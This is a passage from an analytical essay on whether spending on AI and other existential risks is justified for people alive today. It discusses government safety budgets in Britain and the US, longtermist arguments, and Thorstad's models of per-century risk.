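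Shulman and Thornley regard the race as part of the danger because companies and countries may cut corners to be first. There is also a "winner's curse" in which, other things being equal, those who most underestimate the danger are the most likely to deploy a system. A government that drops its precautions because it expects others to drop theirs also gives them more reason to fear the same of it. This is a good argument for an agreement, but it doesn't show that one country should slow down without one.

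A country can also make its caution conditional by offering to accept limits if its rivals accept them too and let others check. In July, AI company employees asked the US government to help make an international slowdown possible. Such a slowdown would address both worries if the checks worked. If a rival could cheat undetected, the agreement would leave the honest country behind, which is the original objection.

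On balance, the objection is strong against a long pause by a leading country with a close and careless rival. It is much weaker against testing, research and limits that everyone accepts. It hardly applies to a country with no leading AI company, because that country has no lead to lose. Such a country might still lose access to useful products if its rules are strict.

### What governments have said and spent

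The most ambitious proposal for an agreement so far comes from Britain. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said that humans must always keep control of AI and that the world was nearing a "dangerous tipping point", at which AI could improve itself without human direction. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute also warned that current safety methods have significant limitations and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems.

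Burnham wants the G20, a group of major economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact". *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) lists four guardrails: AI does what people want, and they can step in when it goes wrong; developers disclose risks and report incidents quickly; independent experts can check how developers manage the risks; and AI serves the public and stays out of the hands of bad actors. Britain is also offering other countries help from its institute, which will publish proposed standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami.

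Free-riding is harder to spot when countries agree to follow common rules than when they agree to split a bill, because a government can sign the compact and then enforce it loosely to help its own companies. It also matters far more that the countries with the most powerful AI companies sign than how many countries do. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain needs the United States and China to take part. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law despite pressure from Parliament. Britain thereby avoids moving first, but its citizens will go without the protection of a domestic law while the talks continue.

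Britain has also increased its spending. In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an extra £120 million for the institute, or $161 million by Hürriyet Daily News' conversion. It also promised £165 million for biosecurity, including a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats, and £130 million for two cyber defense projects. In November, the Prime Minister's Office reported a total of £500 million from the Budget, on top of £200 million from an earlier spending review. That total covers both testing advanced AI and protecting schools, hospitals and councils from cyberattacks, so not all of it is spending against an AI catastrophe.

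The American equivalent is much smaller. The Biden administration's AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in 2025, and Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in June a House committee unanimously approved a bill authorizing $20 million a year for 2027–2032. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million a year, then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody could yet know exactly how much the center needed.

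By November the center had another new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Officials there had also been reporting informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence (PBS News' *AP sources*, 2026). Research can't make people in other countries safer if those countries never see it, so by not publishing, the center also contributes less to any coalition.

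In July the government pledged $5 billion for AI in scientific research, as Kovac (2026) reports in *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research*. Even spread over ten years, that would be $500 million a year, or 50 times the center's 2026 budget, though the center is only one part of federal spending on AI safety.

Under the break-even formula, these safety budgets would have to achieve little to be worth their cost. The next table again uses lives valued at $7 million each, a 7% discount rate and a catastrophe that kills five-ninths of people ten years from now.

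| Spending | Amount | Citizens counted | Break-even cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| US center, fiscal 2026 | $10 million | 330 million | 1 in 65 million |
| US center, one year under the withdrawn amendment | $100 million | 330 million | 1 in 6.5 million |
| British institute, extra funding | $161 million | 70 million | 1 in 850,000 |
| AI share of Shulman and Thornley's package | $10 billion | 330 million | 1 in 65,000 |

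Requirements this small make a good case for larger budgets, but they don't help a government decide what to fund. Almost any project with a slight chance of working would meet them, including many poor ones, so a government still has to compare projects with each other. A project could also raise the risk, and an increase of 1 in 65 million would do as much harm as the good the center's 2026 budget has to do to justify its cost.

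No government appears to have set an AI safety budget this way. The British announcements describe what the money is for but give no estimate of how much it would lower the risk or how many lives it would save. Obernolte was discussing what the center needed to do its job rather than the value of its work to Americans. The closest any government has come is probably the Australian lecture in which Andrew Leigh quoted Jones's spending figures, though the lecture didn't commit anyone to a budget.

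## Whether AI risk stays the top priority once future generations are left out

A program can pass a government's test easily without being the best thing to fund. Longtermists put AI risk first because the future could be so large that hardly any other cause matters as much. Critics of the present-generation case object that if that future is left out, AI safety is at best level with several other causes. They add that it would be a strange coincidence if two such different moral views put the same cause first, and that someone who cared only about people alive today would choose different projects, even within work on existential risk.

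### How much the future has to count

The forum writer who compared causes in August 2022 wanted to test claims that Nanda and Alexander had made earlier that year. Both had argued that the danger from AI was large, but neither had compared in detail how much good a dollar does when spent on AI risk and when spent on other causes. When the writer counted only current lives, the estimates for AI, pandemics, nuclear war, animal welfare and malaria nets fell within a factor of 12 of one another. Estimates this rough could easily be wrong by a factor of 10 to 100, so the writer treated the causes as roughly level. The newer figures, $7,000 per life for AI safety and $4,100 for malaria nets, support the same conclusion.

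Todd agreed, writing that existential risk is probably the top priority only for someone who thinks future generations matter at least 10 to 100 times as much as the present one.

Some arithmetic shows why the multiple has to be so large. If the future counts ten times as much as the people alive now, preventing a permanent catastrophe does 11 times as much good, and the $7,000 falls to about $640. That makes AI safety six times as cost-effective as nets, which is a small lead for an estimate that could be off a hundredfold. If the future counts a hundred times as much, the cost falls to about $70 and the lead grows to nearly 60. (Both figures ignore any good that nets do for later generations.)

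Alexander replied that he wasn't sure what decision these numbers were meant to guide. He argued that ordinary people choosing between keeping their families alive and giving chickens bigger cages would not use QALYs to decide. The effective altruism movement wasn't following such a ranking either, he said, since it was spending more on global health than on AI and animal welfare combined. A perfect philosopher would first have to settle a dozen other awkward questions, such as whether human extinction would do some good by ending factory farming. He said his own view depended on the idea that "the human race going extinct would be extra bad", even compared with billions of deaths.

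Many people probably share that idea, but relying on it means conceding most of the objection. If extinction is worse than the deaths it causes, the argument no longer rests only on the deaths of people alive today. A present-generation case can include living people's own wish for the world to go on, but anyone making that case then has to estimate how much those people would give up for it.

The journalist Matthew Yglesias took a position close to Alexander's in *What's long-term about "longtermism"?*, arguing that reducing existential risk seems important even without big philosophical ideas. The forum writer replied that this was true of society's spending but not of most people's choice of career. Yglesias found the movement's focus on careers eccentric but agreed that his argument did not apply to career choice.

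Todd's better reply is that few people hold the view the objection assumes. He thinks the typical person cares somewhat about future generations and might well rank existential risk above GiveWell's charities after thinking it through. The forum writer also doubted that it makes sense to give full weight to a stranger on another continent but none to a stranger born next year.

A strict presentist has to apply the same rule to the alternatives. Farmed chickens live between 40 days and two years, so most of the hens that benefit from a donation to a campaign against cages hatch after the donation is made. Someone who starts a four-year degree to earn money for malaria nets will mostly protect small children who do not exist yet. Money given for nets today avoids this problem because charities use it within a year or two.

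### An unlikely coincidence

The forum writer also suspected that people were arguing for a conclusion they already held, because they recommended working on AI risk whether or not someone cares about future people.

Effective altruists call this suspicious convergence, after Lewis's essay *Beware surprising and suspicious convergence* (2016). In it, Oliver argues that donating to the opera is the best way to promote the arts. Eleanor says she is more interested in human welfare, and Oliver replies that donating to the opera is best for that too.

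Lewis explains why this should surprise her. Two measures of value are often only loosely related. A fast serve helps in tennis, but the players with the fastest serves are not the best players. Someone who pushes one quality to the extreme usually sacrifices others. Many options also do nearly as well as the top one on the first measure, and one of them will probably do better on whatever else the second measure depends on.

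Agreement is less surprising if there are few options, if the two measures are closely related, or if a few options are far better than the rest. Alexander's post, *“Long-Termism” vs. “Existential Risk”*, gives a reason to think the measures are closely related. He describes an expectation that, within about a century, advanced AI will either end civilization or solve most of its problems. On that view, longtermists and thoughtful short-termists are planning for the same hundred years. He accepts that longtermists might also fund slightly faster economic growth that compounds over centuries, or gradual improvements in society's values, but he rarely sees them do so without a nearer benefit in mind.

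Linch offered a different explanation. Global health donors chose from programs backed by a lot of evidence, while people working on existential risk were willing to consider strange and uncertain projects. People who rule out fewer options might find better ways to save people alive today, whatever their original motive.

These replies make it plausible that AI safety does well on both views, but ranking first on both is a much stronger claim. Lewis thinks the best option on one measure is likely to be pretty good on another, and that this isn't suspicious. But when he made his own person-affecting estimate in 2018, he wrote that people should be suspicious if existential risk had turned out to be the best buy.

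Lewis also suggests that people can notice the problem in themselves when they change their mind about a basic premise but keep all of their practical conclusions and find new justifications for them. Several of his examples are people who accepted the importance of the far future and then decided that their old cause, global poverty or animal welfare, was still the best way to help. He could not think of good examples among people who already worked on the far future, and wondered if that was his own bias. The 2022 posts may be such an example. Bias would not make the posts' conclusion false, as Lewis points out, but it is a reason to want an estimate from someone with no stake in the answer.

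### What each view would fund

Ord's estimates, which Shulman and Thornley use, show how the priorities change. He puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war this century at about 5%, but the chance of one that permanently destroys humanity's potential at only 0.1%. In the next table, a nuclear war is assumed to kill 5 billion people, and an existential catastrophe from AI or a pandemic is assumed to kill all 8 billion.

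| Danger this century | Existential risk | Share of the total | Expected deaths | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 10% | 76% | 800 million | 62% |
| Engineered pandemics | 3% | 23% | 240 million | 19% |
| Nuclear war | 0.1% | 1% | 250 million | 19% |

Nuclear war contributes almost nothing to total existential risk, but it accounts for nearly a fifth of the expected deaths. If an AI catastrophe would kill half of humanity, as Greenblatt guesses, AI's share of the deaths falls to 45%. AI is still the largest danger, but it is no longer far larger than the others. The table somewhat understates the danger of nuclear war, because a badly damaged world would be more vulnerable to other existential catastrophes. It also leaves out pandemics that kill billions without ending humanity, and the cost of reducing each risk.

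The two views differ most about refuges, which are bunkers where a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. Shulman and Thornley call refuges pure longtermist goods, meaning they improve humanity's prospects without doing much for anyone alive today.

The disagreement matters more for pandemics than for AI. A sealed bunker might keep out a virus, but a hostile superintelligence could presumably find it. In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad similarly doubts that a few colonists on Mars would stop a machine that controlled all life on Earth. Linch expected most AI catastrophes to kill either nearly everyone or nearly no one, and preventing one that would kill nearly everyone helps both present and future people.

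Leaving out future generations can also change priorities within AI safety. MacAskill worries that people might solve the technical problem of controlling AI and then use AI to lock in bad values forever. He thinks a large part of the future's expected value could be lost this way. Someone who counts only the present generation has much less reason to work on this, because people alive today would live with those values for only a few decades unless AI greatly extended their lives.

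A longtermist could also reasonably support a pause that would not be justified if only people alive today counted. If successful AI would end most deaths, a year's delay would have to cut AI risk by about 0.75 percentage points to be worthwhile for people alive today. The required cut falls to about 0.07 points if future generations count ten times as much, and to less than 0.01 points if they count a hundred times as much.

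Shulman and Thornley think these differences matter little for governments at current levels of spending. They illustrate this judgment with a hypothetical graph that plots each program by how many American lives it saves per dollar and how much existential risk it removes per dollar. In the graph, most of the programs that do best on existential risk also save enough American lives to pass the official test, so a government that funded every program that passed would remove most of the risk that longtermists want removed.

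Going further would achieve less and less, partly because programs reduce each other's effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance this decade that an engineered pathogen infects more than 1,000 people, and a 10% chance that such an outbreak becomes an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the chance of an outbreak, and a network that monitors wastewater would halve the chance that an outbreak becomes a catastrophe. Either program alone would cut the total risk by 0.5 percentage points, but once one is in place, adding the other would cut it by only 0.25 more.

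This is a good reply for governments, which can fund every program that passes and never have to decide which is best. It doesn't help a donor deciding where to give one more dollar among programs that both views approve of.

### Asking too much of living people

Shulman and Thornley's own objection to the longtermist argument is that it would justify far too much. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, discusses a calculation by Bostrom that shows how. Bostrom imagined a billion people living on Earth at any one time for another billion years, or 10¹⁶ lives in total, and called this conservative. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would then save 100 million lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value in Shulman and Thornley's calculations, a government should be willing to pay $700 trillion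 for that, which is more than twenty times what the United States produces in a year.

Shulman and Thornley warn longtermists against multiplying the number of future lives by official values per life, as Matheny did in 2007. They say a government that took this argument seriously might pay scientists large salaries to stop working on slightly risky technologies, or build underground colonies whose residents could never leave. It would have to raise taxes and cut spending on pensions, medical care, parks and the arts, and its caution about technology might deprive living people of cures for their diseases. They conclude that no democratic government could adopt such a policy and keep it.

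Shulman and Thornley would instead let citizens decide how much to spend on the future. Economists can ask what people would pay to protect themselves and also what they would pay to uphold their moral commitments. Shulman and Thornley call the second amount altruistic willingness to pay. The US Justice Department has already used this idea to assess a rule on wheelchair access. It included what other people would pay to make buildings accessible, and noted that even pennies per person would justify the cost.

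If 330 million Americans were each willing to pay $5 a year to protect future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on projects such as refuges. That is about 4% of the yearly cost of Shulman and Thornley's full package of measures against catastrophes. Longtermists could try to persuade people to pay more. In one survey, 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers asked people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they asked people to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. But respondents didn't have to pay anything, so these results don't show that people would pay even $5.

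Shulman and Thornley ask longtermists to stick to this policy in private as well as in public. They think it respects other citizens' preferences. They also fear that longtermists will be shut out of politics if people suspect them of planning to sacrifice the living.

Ord disagreed in an online discussion of the paper. He pointed out that many people believe everyone matters equally regardless of race or birthplace, and that this belief does not commit them to unlimited sacrifices for strangers. Similarly, someone can believe that people matter equally whenever they live and still accept limits on what a government may force its citizens to give up. Longtermists can also be unsure of their own theory, value political pluralism, or avoid proposing things that voters would reject. Several moral traditions regard extinction as especially bad for reasons that don't involve adding up future lives,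 such as a duty to pass on what earlier generations handed down.

Ord offered his own advice in *The Precipice* as evidence. He estimates there that the world spends less than a thousandth of a percent of its income on existential risks, and suggests raising this at least a hundredfold, so that it exceeds spending on ice cream, with 1% as a possible longer-term target. He thought this was not very different from Shulman and Thornley's recommendation that the United States spend $400 billion, which he put at 2% of a year's GDP.

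A co-author replied that the $400 billion would cover a decade, or about 0.2% a year. They agreed that some longtermist arguments do not go too far, but said a government can't use those arguments to work out how much a program must reduce the risk for each billion dollars it costs.

Ord seems right that longtermists need not support extreme policies. But the limits he describes come from outside the calculation, so a finance ministry still needs a way to decide how much to spend. It could use citizens' willingness to pay, though this would also let people alive now decide how much future people are worth.

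### If the danger never passes

The objection about extreme sacrifices assumes that the expected future is enormous, but Thorstad argues that people who think the risk is high should usually expect a short future.

Suppose every century carries a 10% risk of extinction. The expected number of centuries, including the one in which humanity dies out, is 1 ÷ 0.10, or ten. At a 20% risk it is five, and at 0.1% it is 1,000. *High risk, low reward* gives the formula for the expected value of the future as

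v(1 − r) ÷ r,

where v is the value of one century and r is the risk in each. This counts only the centuries that humanity survives, so it gives nine at a 10% risk.

Suppose this century's risk falls by a hundredth, from 10% to 9.9%. If a century contains 8 billion lives, this saves an expected 0.1% × 8 billion = 8 million lives this century. It also raises the chance that later centuries happen at all. The total expected gain is 0.1% of ten centuries, or 80 million lives.

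| Risk in every century | Expected centuries | Lives saved this century | Lives saved in all centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5 | 16 million | 80 million |
| 10% | 10 | 8 million | 80 million |
| 1% | 100 | 800,000 | 80 million |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 80,000 | 80 million |

The last column is the same in every row because a higher risk makes the cut in risk larger and the future shorter in the same proportion. A higher estimate of AI risk therefore strengthens the present-generation case but not the longtermist one. Leaving out future generations shrinks the benefit a thousandfold at a 0.1% risk, but only tenfold at a 10% risk.

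These figures count everyone who lives this century as part of the present generation. People alive today have about 362 billion years of life left between them, while a century at today's population contains 800 billion years of life. If only the remaining years of people alive today are counted, the gap at a 10% risk is about 22-fold.

Todd's condition, that later centuries count 10 to 100 times as much as this one, holds in Thorstad's model only if the risk stays between about 1% and 9% per century. Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at one in six. If it stayed that high, later centuries would count only five times as much as this one, and longtermists could no longer rely on the size of the future to settle the ranking. One person who works on existential risk wrote that they probably would not do so if they knew the world would end in 1,000 years, which is the expected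 length of the future at a 10% risk per century. They later said that they had put about one tweet's worth of effort into the thought, and that future generations might be much larger than ours.

The problem of extreme sacrifices also shrinks. With a 10% risk in every century, Bostrom's population of one billion would have an expected future of ten centuries instead of ten million. The most a government should pay for the tiny cut in risk he describes falls from $700 trillion to $700 million.

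In some estimates, biosecurity is less cost-effective than global health work even when future generations are counted. One model in the biosecurity paper from which Lewis took his figure put the cost of saving a year of life at $18–50. Thorstad recalculates this as $35,000–100,000 by assuming that total risk is 20% per century and that the money lowers only this century's risk. Saving a year of life with malaria nets costs about $68.

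Longtermists can avoid this problem if the danger is temporary. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls permanently to 0.1%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk is then worth 16 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk stays at 20%. But the dangerous period has to be short. If it lasts ten centuries, the value falls to 2.8 centuries, and if it lasts fifty, the value falls to a tenth of a century.

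In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad examines three reasons to expect such a fall in risk and finds none convincing: humanity might grow wiser, richer societies might spend more on safety, or people might spread to other planets. For example, a country with 5% of the world's population already has a stake in 5% of the lives at risk, so a world government would have at most 20 times as much reason to act. Longtermists who think today's risk is high need a far larger drop in risk than that could explain.

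He deliberately leaves out a fourth reason, that advanced AI could itself end the dangerous period by managing the other risks. This is a serious gap here, because someone who expects AI either to destroy civilization or to solve most of its problems, as Alexander describes, already believes the danger is temporary. For that person, surviving the arrival of AI could still be worth an enormous number of future lives. But they have to defend the belief that the danger is temporary, and pointing out how many people the universe could hold is not enough.

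The future could also be smaller than longtermists assume even if nothing goes wrong. Thorstad cites a projection by two economists in which the fertility rate settles at 1.66 births per woman. At that rate, only 20–30 billion more people would ever be born, about three times the number alive now and well short of Todd's minimum. The projection leaves out digital minds, which could far outnumber humans, and birth rates over many centuries are very hard to predict.

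Thorstad accepts that some work on existential risk might be worth funding for the sake of people alive today, and says his argument does little to challenge that.

### Which conclusion the objection defeats

For a donor who counts only people alive today, the objection defeats conclusion (c), that AI risk is the best use of the next dollar. The argument from present deaths does not establish that AI safety is a better use of money than malaria nets, and the available estimates are too uncertain to settle the question. Such a donor might still be right to choose AI safety, especially if they think the danger is close or know of an unusually good project.

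Conclusions (a) and (b) hold even if AI risk is not the top priority. Society can be spending too little on AI safety, and a government program can be worth its cost, even if a donor could save more lives elsewhere. Todd thinks the top ranking depends on counting future generations, but also thinks the US government should spend more on existential risk just to protect its own citizens.
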